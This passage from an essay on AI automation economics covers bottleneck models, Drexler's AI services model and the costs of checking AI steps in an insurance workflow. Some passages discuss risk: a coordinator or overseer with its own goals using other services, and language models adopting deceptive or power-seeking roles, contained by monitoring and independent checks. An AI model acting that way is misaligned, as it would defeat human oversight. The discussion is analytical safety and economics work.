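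For example, with two tasks and σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If both tasks produce 1, output is 0.5. If the second produces ten times as much, output rises to 0.91. Even if the second becomes infinite, output reaches only 1, the level of the first task. Jones and Tonetti call a task that limits output in this way a weak link. The limit is stricter than in Kremer's formula, where doubling any one quality doubles output and a ceiling exists only because no step can be better than perfect.

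Jones and Tonetti use the model to calculate what would happen if AI made some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output grows by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US output. Infinitely productive software would make the economy about 2% richer at σ = 0.5, and less than 1% richer at σ = 0.3. Automating all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy, would make it a little under a fifth richer at σ = 0.3. According to Conversable Economist, a later essay by Jones puts the gain at 19% even if AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that figure at σ = 0.2.

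A lot depends on σ. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of about 0.3 to 0.7 for how easily capital replaces labor, and argue that these are upper limits for σ because they include the effect of firms automating more tasks. They also point out that computing's share of business income fell from about 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0%, even though a chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

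### A ceiling for free tools

Amdahl's law gives a simpler calculation for a single workflow, with working hours in place of computing time. Suppose a handler spends ten hours on each claim, tools eliminate seven of those hours, and the other three can't be reduced. She can then finish at most 10/3, or about 3.3, times as many claims in the same working week. If running and checking the tools adds an hour of coordination per claim, the maximum falls to 2.5 times as many.

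The ceiling assumes that people can move to the work that remains. Jones and Tonetti's formula for infinite automation keeps everyone on their original tasks, and with s = 0.7 and σ = 0.3 it gives a factor of only 1.7. The ceiling also assumes that each claim needs a fixed amount of the remaining work. If a free analysis of the photographs can replace part of a phone call, the remaining work takes less than three hours.

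| Output after 70% of the work becomes free (before = 1) | Fixed proportions (σ near 0) | Some substitution (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| People stay on their old tasks | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| People move to the remaining tasks | 3.3 | 5.6 |

The bottom row generously treats all the work as equally divided labor that anyone can do. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes both extremes, one where people move freely to tasks that AI can't yet do and one where they don't move at all. It describes free movement as the case with relatively weak bottlenecks, which may therefore overestimate how fast AI affects the economy. In an insurance office, some of the people who used to type up invoices could learn to question plumbers, but probably not all of them and not at once.

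In the fixed-proportions case, automating each additional share of the work adds more output than the last. Automating the first 10% of the hours lets the handler finish 1.1 times as many claims. Going from 70% to 80% raises that multiple from 3.3 to 5, and going from 80% to 90% raises it to 10. In claims handling, much of what remains is the work between the steps, so an insurer that has already bought good narrow tools has more to gain from an agent that coordinates them than it had before it bought any.

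A set of narrow tools that did the same work as an agent would produce the same gain, because the gain comes from removing the bottleneck, whatever kind of system removes it. The case for agents still needs a separate reason to think that planning systems will do this work better or more cheaply.

### Seventy years of automation and the next fifty

Jones and Tonetti also used their model to estimate how much automation contributed to past growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labor don't explain. Total factor productivity in US private business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023.

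Jones and Tonetti find that automating a task adds nothing to productivity at the moment of the switch, because a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as machines keep improving while people barely improve at any given task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, but the machines they already used had improved just as they did, at least 87% of productivity growth would have been lost. In the software industry, stopping new automation in 1987 would have removed at least half of productivity growth.

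For narrow tools, this suggests that perfecting a form reader soon stops paying. Most of the growth came from using machines for more tasks.

The weak point is how Jones and Tonetti counted automated tasks. They had a language model, OpenAI's Deep Research, list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By this count, automation of private business rose from about a third of tasks in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the minimum advantage of machines drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1 in private business and becomes negative in software. The results are less sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would still have removed 57% of productivity growth.

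Jones and Tonetti used the model to project growth in two scenarios. In both, automation produces new ideas, which speed up further automation. In the slower scenario, AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. Whether AI eventually does every task or leaves 3% of them to people forever makes no visible difference for 75 years. In the faster scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless there are essential tasks that only people can do.

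Jones's slides from May 2026 contain somewhat faster figures, with growth of 13% in the computer-industry version. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, dates that figure to 2040 and argues that it is still too low. Its author expects at least 30%. In this view, σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor, and what matters then is how fast AI takes over new tasks. The historical rate of about 2% of the remaining tasks a year comes from machines built for one task at a time, while recent AI systems transfer what they learn from one task to another. The author expects robots that can do general labor about as well as a typical person around the end of this decade.

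Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the disagreement largely to weak links. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a 2025 model by Davidson and colleagues, which can produce explosive growth, sets σ to 1 and so "eliminates bottlenecks by construction".

Bayesian Investor's objection matters for the choice between narrow tools and general agents. Each additional task needs another narrow tool, which firms have to pay to integrate, and this could keep automation close to its historical pace even if every tool were excellent. A quick-learning general system of the kind Carlsmith describes could remove the remaining weak links much sooner. Even fast progress may take a while to show up in growth, though. In a paper with the same title as the slides, Jones argues that growth accelerates only once automation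 has removed the vast majority of weak links.

### When one bad step doesn't spoil the whole

All these models make production look more fragile than it often is. An insurer can usually correct a mistake before it pays a claim, whereas Challenger's crew could not replace a seal after launch. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the errors at each step and has someone redo the work at the original quality of 0.9. Quality then rises to 0.97 at each step and 0.87 for the whole claim, which is about as good as upgrading four of the five tools to 0.99. Whether review is cheaper than upgrading depends on the reviewer's cost and on whether she sees enough of the file to notice the errors.

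Multiplying the qualities also assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated. If every step fails on the same difficult tenth of claims, 90% of claims come out right instead of 59%. Failures probably cluster on the same claims more often in a general system that uses one model throughout than in five tools from different suppliers. Multiplying the general system's accuracy at each step would then underestimate how often it gets the whole claim right. The same clustering would make it a poor reviewer of its own work, since it would tend to miss its own errors.

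Firms can remove some steps altogether. An insurer might pay a fixed sum for small losses and skip the estimate, which would leave four steps at 0.9 and raise the result from 0.59 to 0.66. It would overpay some customers and underpay others, but for a freezer full of spoiled food that may cost less than working out the exact loss. Jones and Tonetti's model can't represent this because it has a fixed list of tasks, all of which are essential. They told the language model to list only tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist, and they treat a new method as a new way of doing an old task. Their projections therefore leave out any gains from redesigning a workflow to remove a bottleneck.

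Tasks can also replace one another. Good photographs may make a visit to the house unnecessary, and a careful reading of the invoice may save a phone call. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, automating all cognitive work raises output by a little under a fifth when σ is 0.3 and more than triples it when σ is 0.75. At σ = 1 the gain is infinite. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) shows that the relation between tasks can depend on what a firm knows about its workers. In its model, workers know which tasks they prefer and the firm doesn't. Automating one task lowers the marginal cost of the others when this information gap matters little, but can raise it when the gap matters a lot. An insurer therefore can't infer σ for its own claims department from estimates for the whole economy.

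## The comprehensive AI services reply

The O-ring and bottleneck models do not specify what kind of system should do the work between the steps of an insurance claim. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that this system can be another bounded service, which an insurer could buy much as it buys a form reader.

Drexler argued that general capability will come from a growing collection of AI services. In a summary of Drexler's report, the AI researcher Rohin Shah explains that an AI service delivers a limited result for a given task, using limited time and resources. Drexler was arguing against a common expectation that AI development will end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the form of a single self-improving agent with every ability that people have.

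The limits apply to the system's job, and its knowledge can be as broad as that job requires. In a 2018 talk with the same title as the report, Drexler described a translation service that only turns one text into another but uses knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, because all of these improve a translation.

### Coordination as one more service

Drexler writes that the practical value of AI systems depends on the scope, quality and reliability of the services they deliver, and on the time, money and effort it takes to get them. The customer with the flooded kitchen doesn't care whether one system or twenty handled her claim. A unified agent therefore has to deliver better services than a set of separate tools, or deliver them with less time, money or effort, and it might do so by avoiding the work of joining the tools.

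Drexler answers the objection about integration cost by treating the building of services as itself a service. No single service needs every ability, but customers keep asking for new services, so an economy needs a general capacity to create them. Drexler breaks this work into ordinary engineering tasks that AI can take over: defining what a system should do, designing it, testing it, deploying it, collecting feedback and upgrading it. Shah notes that a service that creates services could train a new AI system or assemble existing ones. An insurer could then have another service connect its form reader to its policy checker. Drexler also expected AI to help write "glue code", the software that connects programs not designed to work together.

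Drexler treats the running cost of coordination the same way. A complete set of services would include one that coordinates the others and presents them through a single interface, so the collection would look to the user like one very capable assistant. He therefore regards the "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services as equivalent to the "general" in AGI.

The last part of the argument is that people who expect a unified agent to do better must explain why. An agent that handles a whole claim still needs a part that reads, a part that prices floors and a part that carries the plumber's remark from one to the other. Calling the system an agent doesn't explain how these parts work together. Drexler argues that if a breakthrough made that integration possible inside an agent, developers could use the same breakthrough to join separate services.

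This is a good argument that services could in principle do anything an agent could do, but a much weaker one about what combining them would cost. A single trained system forms links between its abilities during training without anyone specifying them, whereas a person or another AI system has to build and maintain each link between separate services. Drexler can reply that building links is itself a service, but that lowers the cost only once AI is good at building them. If capable agents become available before then, firms will have a reason to buy them.

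Drexler expected AI services to arrive before AGI agents, because services grow out of ordinary research and development, whereas he thought agents would require conceptual breakthroughs. Shah agreed about the order but expected unified agents to outperform services eventually, since systems trained as a whole had already outperformed structured ones in vision and language.

Drexler also responded to the complaint that systems with many distinct parts would be expensive to develop. He thought people saw structure as an added expense because they started by imagining a unified system and then asked how to divide it. Developers in 2019 mostly started with parts. For example, they combined components for vision, planning and speech to make a self-driving car that could hold a conversation. But many developers now start with a general model that can already read, write and plan, and for them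 dividing up the work may add to the cost.

### How much a manager needs to know

Drexler uses the division of labor to argue that a coordinator doesn't need to know everything its services know. If it did, it would be hard to build. People can learn organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations separately and at the same time because each subject depends so little on the others. In daily work, too, most information stays within a specialty. The manager of a chemical plant has to know what the chemists can deliver and when, which takes only a little chemistry. Drexler concludes that merging all these jobs in one system would bring little benefit, and that such a system would have to recreate the division of labor internally, where nobody could see it.

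A coordinator can also reduce the number of connections. If an insurer uses n services and each exchanges information directly with every other, the insurer needs n(n − 1)/2 connections, or 190 for 20 services. If the 20 services communicate only with a coordinator, the insurer needs 20 connections.

The flooded kitchen claim only partly fits this picture. The estimating tool may work through hundreds of prices for flooring and labor, and the coordinator needs only the total. But with the plumber's remark, the coordinator needs the detail itself. It could ask the form reader for anything that bears on the cause of the leak, but only if it already knows that the policy treats sudden and slow leaks differently. A good coordinator therefore has to know the parts of each specialty that affect the others. That may be very little in a chemical plant but a lot in insurance, where many disputes depend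 on one fact in one document.

Drexler's most interesting evidence comes from a translation system that Google researchers described in 2017. One component sent fragments of each sentence to a few small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. During training, the small networks specialized in different aspects of grammar and meaning, though nobody had assigned them these roles. Drexler takes this as a sign that specialization helps even with what looks like a single task, such as translating a sentence.

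The example supports specialization better than it supports separate services. The manager and the specialists learned together as parts of one system, and no engineer defined what passed between them. An insurer that buys five tools from five suppliers doesn't get tools that have learned to work together. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also argues for specialized AI, on the ground that even humans may not be truly general, but the value of specialists is a separate question from the cost of connecting them.

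### Finding a service for each task

With thousands of services, a coordinator needs a way to find the right one. Drexler proposes placing tasks and services in the same vector space. Deep learning systems already represent images, sentences and products as vectors (lists of tens to thousands of numbers) and learn to give similar things similar vectors. A task's vector would reflect the kind of work, its subject, the output required and constraints such as speed or safety. Training would place each service close to the tasks it does well.

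To measure how close a request q is to a service s, the system can calculate their cosine similarity:

cos(q, s) = (q · s) / (|q| × |s|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, and it is usually close to 0 if they are random and have many dimensions. The calculation takes little computing power, even for very large collections. Drexler cites an algorithm that could find the 100 nearest neighbors among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on one processor. The retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalog of billions of items.

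Drexler pictures each service as a tile that covers a region of the space of tasks, with larger tiles for broader services. A request that falls into a gap between tiles goes to a second layer of services, which build or adapt a service for the new task. If they fail, the request goes to a third layer of research systems that can search for new designs, training methods and data. Each layer can handle more tasks than the one before, but is slower and more expensive to use for the first time.

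The kitchen claim would pass through the first layer. The coordinator would send the documents to the nearest reading service, the extracted facts and the policy to a coverage service, and the photographs to an estimating service. It would then pass the estimate to services that draft the settlement and pay the customer.

Now suppose a different customer's home battery overheats on her kitchen wall and releases a gas that leaves an acidic residue on the wiring and metal fittings. No estimating service has ever priced this kind of damage. A toy version of the space with four dimensions shows what the coordinator would find. Each task or service has four numbers showing whether it involves photographs, buildings, water and chemicals, in that order.

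| Request | Similarity to flood estimator (1, 1, 1, 0) | Similarity to car-dent estimator (1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded floor (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Acidic residue (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The flood estimator is the nearest service for both requests, so a coordinator that always chose the nearest service would send it the battery claim and receive a price for drying out the kitchen. To recognize that no service suits a claim, the coordinator needs a limit on how far a service can be from the task. Drexler suggests that in a well-trained space this distance would predict how well the service performs. The insurer could then set the limit according to the accuracy it requires. But the system has to learn those predictions from past performance, and they are likely to be least reliable for new kinds of damage.

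If the coordinator does recognize the gap, a service in the second layer might take the flood estimator, which can already identify kitchen materials in a photograph, and train it further on chemical damage. It has only one example so far, so the sensible course would be to ask a restoration firm for advice and have a human handler settle the first few claims. The files from those claims could then become training data. Drexler expects that asking people for advice will often be economical.

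Whether a new service is worth building depends on how many similar claims will follow. If it costs $20,000 to build and test and saves $200 per claim, the insurer needs 100 claims to break even. Common types of damage will easily produce that many, but many unusual claims will not be followed by similar ones. For these, the insurer needs either a person or a very broad service that can work out how to handle unfamiliar claims. Such a service would have to plan, and it would be most useful on the unusual claims where the argument for planning agents is strongest.

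Drexler's mechanism also needs somebody to state the task first. If the coordinator asks for a comparison between the plumber's note and the policy's exclusions, the system can find a service to make it, but the difficulty in the kitchen claim was that nobody asked for that comparison. Finding the nearest service settles which tool to use, but the coordinator must still notice what needs doing and decide the order.

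Developers have been slow to build even the directory. *Agentic AI Frameworks* (2025), a review of software for building AI agents, found that these packages made only limited use of existing web standards for describing and coordinating services. It recommended adding registries where programs could look up available services.

### The kind of agent Drexler rejects

Drexler accepts that agents are useful. Asked in 2018 whether they might be more useful than separate services, he replied that "agents are great" and that the question was what kind and for what scope. He describes many of the services he wants as agents, because they pursue goals, plan and interact with the world. His standard example is self-driving cars. In his model, AI development supplies agents as products for particular jobs.

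He argued that a general agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals of its own would offer no compelling practical value to a society that already had comprehensive services. He still thought people would probably build one unless somebody actively prevented it, because so many dream of achieving AGI. He also granted that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

Drexler and Carlsmith therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Suppose an insurer uses a system that plans how to handle a claim, phones the plumber, changes its plan and closes the file within a fixed budget. Carlsmith would count this as agentic planning, and Drexler would call it an agent service. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require agents to modify themselves, and Drexler allows services to have very broad knowledge of the world. So Drexler's model gives little reason to doubt that firms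 will want systems that plan. The model is reassuring because each system has limited goals, time and resources, but those limits may not carry over to the joined system.

### Ngo's dilemma

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) accepted part of the model after several conversations with Drexler. He expected services to be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding the law as they do.

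Ngo objected that a powerful service is hard to make safe on its own, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's example of a task that doesn't split was writing the critique itself, which required keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. That impression came from conversations and essays, drew on a wide range of background knowledge and changed as the writing went on. Ngo could not see how separate services would share the work of understanding a high-level idea, or how a service that understood it would pass that understanding to one that wrote essays. A difficult insurance claim is somewhat similar, since a handler's suspicion about page four affects how she reads page nine.

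Ngo accepted that an AGI might well have modules, but objected to requiring people to specify, or even understand, each module's role and interfaces, because we aren't smart enough to know how the best cognitive structures work. Ngo argued that without this requirement "service" loses its meaning, since we could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

Ngo also argued that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If many services need similar faculties, a single system would probably be more efficient than separate ones, especially if it could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. If the services remained separate, Ngo added, an overseer would have to combine them for new tasks. The overseer would need a broad understanding of the world, and it might have to run for very long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals of its own,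 it could use all the other services to pursue them.

The best answer available from Drexler is that a single service can handle a task that can't be divided, since the definition of a service doesn't require it to be small. Writing an essay about an idea can be one service that delivers a finished text by a deadline, just as translation is one service despite the knowledge it requires. Other services can criticize the draft without having the writer's full understanding of the subject.

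A service that can do all this is powerful, which moves the problem to the other side of Ngo's dilemma. Drexler proposes guarding against powerful services by surrounding them with others. Independent systems can make competing proposals, review one another's work and look for flaws, and developers can limit what information each one receives and keeps. These checks work best where a reviewer can recognize a bad result. A reviewer can spot an arithmetic error in a repair estimate without knowing how the estimator works, but will find it much harder to judge the overall impression an essay gives of an idea, or a coordinator's decision that a claim needed no further questions.

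As for the overseer, Drexler later pointed out that proposing a long-term plan can be a short task. A system could write a plan for a disputed claim in a few minutes. Another system could review the plan, a person could approve it, and others could carry out the steps. When the plumber's answer made the plan out of date, a planning service would start again with the updated file. No system would have to pursue the claim for months. The drawback is that each new planner has to work out from the file everything the last one had inferred, including any tentative conclusions it didn't record.

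Ngo was largely right about the narrow, separately developed systems of 2019. Developers found it more efficient to train general models whose abilities serve many tasks, as the point about shared faculties suggested. But a general model doesn't have to be an agent with open-ended goals. Developers can use the same model for a series of short tasks, and Drexler based the later versions of his view on that possibility.

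### One model in many roles

Drexler restated the model in 2023 as the open agency model, after large language models had shown that one system could write, translate, program and plan. In this version, some AI systems propose plans, others criticize and compare them, people choose, and further systems carry out limited tasks with schedules and budgets. Monitoring then informs the next revision. Drexler compares this with how organizations build factories or develop drugs. He accepts that a single agent may be efficient and safe for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving or playing board games.

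The parts no longer need to be narrow in ability. "Division of labor does not imply division of competence," Drexler writes, and large models of any capability could fill any or all of the roles. In an insurance claim, the same model could read the invoice, check the policy and criticize the settlement, under different instructions each time. It would still count as a narrow tool in each role because of how the insurer uses it.

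In *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks* (2023), Drexler considers why anyone would divide work into roles if a single model can do everything. He argues that if the model can also help design the roles and then fill them, dividing the work would take little effort, so there is little reason to give up the transparency and control it brings.

Two similar roles may need only different prompts. If a role requires further training, the developer can spread that cost over many copies of the model, whereas a firm has to train each human employee. Checking and repeating work requires paying for computing time instead of salaries.

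Drexler also answers the argument from machine learning's "bitter lesson", the observation that simple, general methods have repeatedly beaten elaborate ones designed by hand. He says the lesson is about how developers build and train models, and doesn't mean that complex jobs will have simple workflows: "A universal model would not imply a universal prompt." A workflow's structure comes from the job and from people's wish to understand the result, and the model can propose much of that structure.

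This version deals with much of the integration problem. Every role can read ordinary language, so engineers don't have to translate between five suppliers' data formats. The policy checker can receive the plumber's invoice itself instead of a category such as "burst pipe". Ngo's overall impression can still be lost when one role hands over to the next, but the second role can at least read everything the first one read.

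*Dr. AGENTONOMICS* (2026) describes a small system of this type for teaching business administration. Its four roles, which include a tutor, a lecturer and a design consultant, share a knowledge base and call the same models in different ways. Adding a role to the workflow doesn't require another set of models.

If one model filled every role, it would tend to miss its own errors when reviewing a claim. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system of more than 50 specialized agents that addresses this problem. Planners turn a request into an ordered set of steps, executors route the work, writers produce the output for each data source, and critics check it. The writers and critics run on models from different companies, so that a critic can catch errors that models with the same training would share. If critics disagree, the system passes the case to a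 larger model.

This is close to Drexler's open agency, except that AI systems do most of the choosing. It also brings back some of the work that a shared model removes, since somebody has to maintain connections to several suppliers and decide which critic to believe.

Drexler's later model relies much less on weak systems for safety. In 2019, an insurer could be somewhat reassured that its form reader could do nothing else. A general model told to read forms can do many other things, and Drexler warns that language models can readily adopt the role of a deceptive or power-seeking agent. He relies on short tasks, limited stakes and independent checks to contain the consequences. The later version therefore makes services easier to combine but depends more on the checks, so Ngo's dilemma remains in a milder form.

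### Cheaper coordination and the return of specialists

By June 2025, Drexler accepted that the cost objection had been right about the past. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he writes that coordination costs had undercut the value of specialized models even where it was practical to build them. Developers had to choose specialists, preserve context between them and manage the workflow. Creating specialists was also hard, because people who understood cardiology or materials science rarely knew how to train a model. AI companies found it easier to spend money on a larger general model.

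Drexler believes both barriers are falling, because AI can now help experts build specialized models and can coordinate those models. He expects the gains to compound, since better coordination makes more specialization worthwhile, and more specialization makes good coordination more valuable. Large models would remain as generalists that interpret the request, keep track of the context and choose which queries to send to smaller models, which would supply detailed knowledge.

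The economic case rests on how training costs grow with model size. The computation needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, multiplied by the amount of training text. Developers get the best results by increasing the text in proportion to the parameters, so the computation grows with the square of the model's size. A model one-tenth as large needs about one-hundredth as much computation to train. Drexler uses this relationship to compare ways of spending the same computing budget. The last column follows from his assumptions.

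| Number of models | Parameters in each | Parameters in total | Training text in total (one large model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | 500 billion | 1 |
| 100 | 50 billion | 5 trillion | 10 |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 50 trillion | 100 |

Drexler concludes that the smaller models could together hold 10 to 100 times as much information and produce 10 to 100 times as much output per dollar, but he says the comparison covers only computation. As the last column shows, the 10,000 small models would need 100 times as much text between them as the large one to use all the extra capacity. If they trained on much of the same text instead, they would learn many of the same things. Every specialist also needs some general knowledge, if only to understand its instructions. Adapting an existing model avoids part of the cost but doesn't supply missing data.

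Drexler's best concrete example is Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford in which one language model directs 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. An AI agent helped assemble the collection, so AI did part of the integration work as well as the coordination. His evidence for wider adoption is much weaker. It is a paragraph that an AI model wrote from another AI system's research report, and he says he didn't verify it and asks readers not to cite it as fact.

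Drexler also thinks firms will avoid some coordination instead of automating it. In *The Bypass Principle* (early 2025), he describes how software developers and their customers negotiate requirements through long rounds of meetings. AI systems could hold many of these conversations in parallel, track conflicts between the answers and propose options. Similarly, an insurer might ask a customer what caused a leak while she is filing the claim, so that nobody has to find out later.

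He adds that automating 90% of a production process could multiply human output about tenfold, and that focusing on the remaining 10% would distract from the scale of the change. But tenfold is the maximum under Amdahl's law, and any added coordination lowers it, so the remaining work matters a good deal.

Around the start of 2026, Drexler wrote in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that multi-component systems had become dominant and orchestration had become central. He presents this as confirmation of the services model. But one would also expect this if firms were buying general agents that use tools, since a system like Biomni fits both descriptions. The number of components can't settle which view is right. It would help more to know how much of the planning a single model does, how long it keeps control, and how much it can change without approval.

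Drexler acknowledges that this concentrates risk in the coordinator. He suggests limiting the coordinator's knowledge and monitoring which specialists it calls, but warns that it "could direct enormous AI resources while in itself having minimal capabilities." If an insurer restricted its coordinator's knowledge too tightly, the coordinator would be less likely to recognize why the plumber's remark mattered.

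## How much do hand-offs and checks cost in a chain of AI steps?

An insurer that divides a claim among specialized services, as Drexler recommends, has to decide how finely to divide it. Economists have studied the same decision for human workers. Adam Smith thought the size of the market was the main limit on specialization. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), Becker and Murphy argued that the cost of coordinating specialists is usually a tighter limit.

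In their model, a team of n workers splits a job into n equal parts, and output per worker is

y = B(n) − C(n)

B is what each worker produces before coordination costs. It rises with n because people get better at tasks when they concentrate on fewer of them. C is the cost per worker of coordinating the team, which also rises with n. The team should grow until one more specialist adds as much to C as to B.

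Suppose that in a team of n people, each worker produces B = 10√n before coordination costs of C = n. The best team has 25 people, and each produces 25 after coordination costs. If the cost of coordinating a team of any given size halves, so that C is n/2, the best team has 100 people and each produces 50. Coordination then costs 50 per worker instead of 25, because the team is four times as large. This supports Drexler's expectation that cheaper coordination will bring more specialization, but it also means firms may not spend any less on coordination.

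Becker and Murphy use the example of pediatricians, most of whom treat all kinds of childhood illness. Pediatricians would know more if each studied a single disease, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists. Doctors do specialize in illnesses that take extensive knowledge to detect and treat, such as childhood cancer. Like these parents, the customer with the flooded kitchen can't be expected to know that her claim depends on how long a joint had been leaking.

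The benefits of specialization are probably smaller for AI than for people. In Becker and Murphy's model, workers start out identical and specialize because each has limited time to learn and practice. Developers can copy a trained model, so every copy has whatever the original learned about both invoices and policies. Some of the coordination costs also differ. AI tools don't shirk as members of a large team might, but an insurer that depends on five suppliers gives each of them a chance to raise its price.

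Becker and Murphy treat coordination as a single cost. To find out which part matters most for AI, it helps to separate the time people spend checking AI's work from the time they spend passing work to each other.

### One check for several steps

Demirer and colleagues model a firm that must complete every step of a workflow in a fixed order and wants to use as little human time as possible. A person needs tᴹ minutes to do a step manually. If AI does the step, a person needs tᴬ minutes per attempt to give the instructions and check the result. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the person keeps trying until one does. That takes 1/q attempts on average, so the expected human time is tᴬ/q.

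When AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last result. All the steps have to succeed in the same attempt, so the expected time for a chain of n steps is

tᴬ / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where tᴬ is the checking time for the last step. The success rates multiply, as qualities do in Kremer's model, but here a failure costs human time instead of spoiling the product.

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, and AI estimates the damage and drafts the settlement, each with a success rate of 0.9. The expected time is 10/0.81, or 12.3 minutes. If AI also checks the policy, with a success rate of 0.95, the expected time rises to 13.0 minutes. If a person checks the policy instead, in 5 minutes, the total is 17.3 minutes, so the insurer should give that step to AI.

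This is surprising because, as a separate step, the policy check takes a person 5 minutes, whereas having AI do it and somebody review the result would take 10/0.95, or about 10.5 minutes. Standard models of automation would therefore assign the step to the person, who has a comparative advantage in it. In a chain, nobody reviews the policy result separately, so the only downside of including the step is a slightly higher risk that the chain fails.

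AI doesn't have to be very good at the step for this to work. If its success rate at the policy check is q, the longer chain takes 12.3/q minutes, and the alternative takes 12.3 + 5. The two are equal when

q = 12.3 / (12.3 + 5) ≈ 0.71

The required success rate rises as the rest of the chain gets slower or less reliable. If the estimate and the draft already took 25 minutes, AI would have to get the policy check right 83% of the time.

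Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example with three steps. The first takes a person 25 minutes, and AI succeeds at it 95% of the time. The second takes a person 6 minutes, and AI succeeds only 30% of the time. The third is easy for AI. Giving all three steps to AI takes the least time, an expected 15.6 minutes, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to whichever of the two would take less time on that step alone. Giving AI the unreliable middle step saves time overall because it connects the long first step to the check at the end.

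### Finding the best plan

Each step's best treatment depends on its neighbors, so a firm can't decide one step at a time. It also can't easily compare every plan, since a workflow of 20 steps has about 166 million of them. Demirer and colleagues solve the problem with dynamic programming, a method that builds the best plan for a long workflow from the best plans for shorter ones. If C[k] is the least time needed for the first k steps, then C[0] = 0 and

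C[k] = the smaller of
- C[k − 1] + tᴹₖ, where a person does step k
- the lowest value of C[j] + tᴬₖ / (qⱼ₊₁ × … × qₖ) for any j below k, where AI does every step from j + 1 to k

Suppose a person handling the claim needs 5 minutes for the policy check, 30 for the estimate and 15 for the draft. For each step, the table shows the expected minutes for each way of finishing the work up to that step, using the best plan for the earlier steps.

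| Work completed | Person does the latest step | AI does only the latest step | AI does the latest two | AI does all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check | **5.0** | 10.5 | | |
| Policy check and estimate | 35.0 | 16.1 | **11.7** | |
| All three steps | 26.7 | 22.8 | 17.3 | **13.0** |

A person should do the policy check if it is the insurer's last step, but AI should do both the check and the estimate if the estimate follows. The method needs only 230 comparisons for 20 steps, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the workflow's length.

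### When trying again doesn't help

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success as the last. That may be reasonable if the tools' mistakes are random, but some claims are hard. If the tools never pass the plumber's note to the policy checker, running them again will produce the same wrong answer.

Suppose instead that the insurer lets AI try once, and a person does the work manually if the result fails the check. If AI does all three steps, the expected time is 10 minutes for the check plus 23% of 50 minutes, or 21.5 minutes. If a person checks the policy first, the expected time is 23.6 minutes. AI should still do the policy check, but the saving falls from 4.4 minutes to 2.0, and the required success rate rises from 0.71 to 0.90.

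Assuming that reruns take little human time also favors long chains that usually fail. If every step has the same success rate q and every check takes equally long, human time per step is lowest when the chain has about −1/ln(q) steps. That is 9 or 10 steps at a success rate of 0.9, and about 100 steps at 0.99. In both cases the chain would fail roughly 63% of the time. Few insurers would accept a process in which a handler rejects most of the results she checks, even if it used less of her time in theory.

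Demirer and colleagues also assume that a check takes the same time however many steps come before it. They acknowledge that a longer chain might take longer to check, but argue that chaining would still be worthwhile as long as the extra time was less than the added step would take on its own. In the claim example, the limit is somewhat stricter because the person repeats the check after each failure. If every unchecked step adds 3.2 minutes to the final check, AI should no longer do the policy step, even though a person needs 5 minutes to do it. A handler who has to reopen the policy to judge the settlement letter could easily spend that much extra time.

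### Errors the check misses

The assumption that the check catches every error matters most. Suppose instead that it catches only 80% of errors and never rejects good work. Suppose also, for now, that a person who checks the policy herself makes no mistakes.

| | Expected human time | Accepted claims with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Person checks the policy, AI does the other two steps | 16.8 minutes | 4.5% |
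| AI does all three steps | 12.3 minutes | 5.7% |
| AI does all three steps, and the check catches only 20% of policy errors | 11.9 minutes | 8.4% |

Giving the policy check to AI now saves 4.5 minutes per claim but lets through about 1.2 more errors per hundred claims. If a handler's time costs $40 an hour, the time saved is worth about $3 per claim. The switch is therefore worthwhile only if an undetected error costs less than about $260 on average, which might be true of claims for spoiled food but not of claims for a kitchen.

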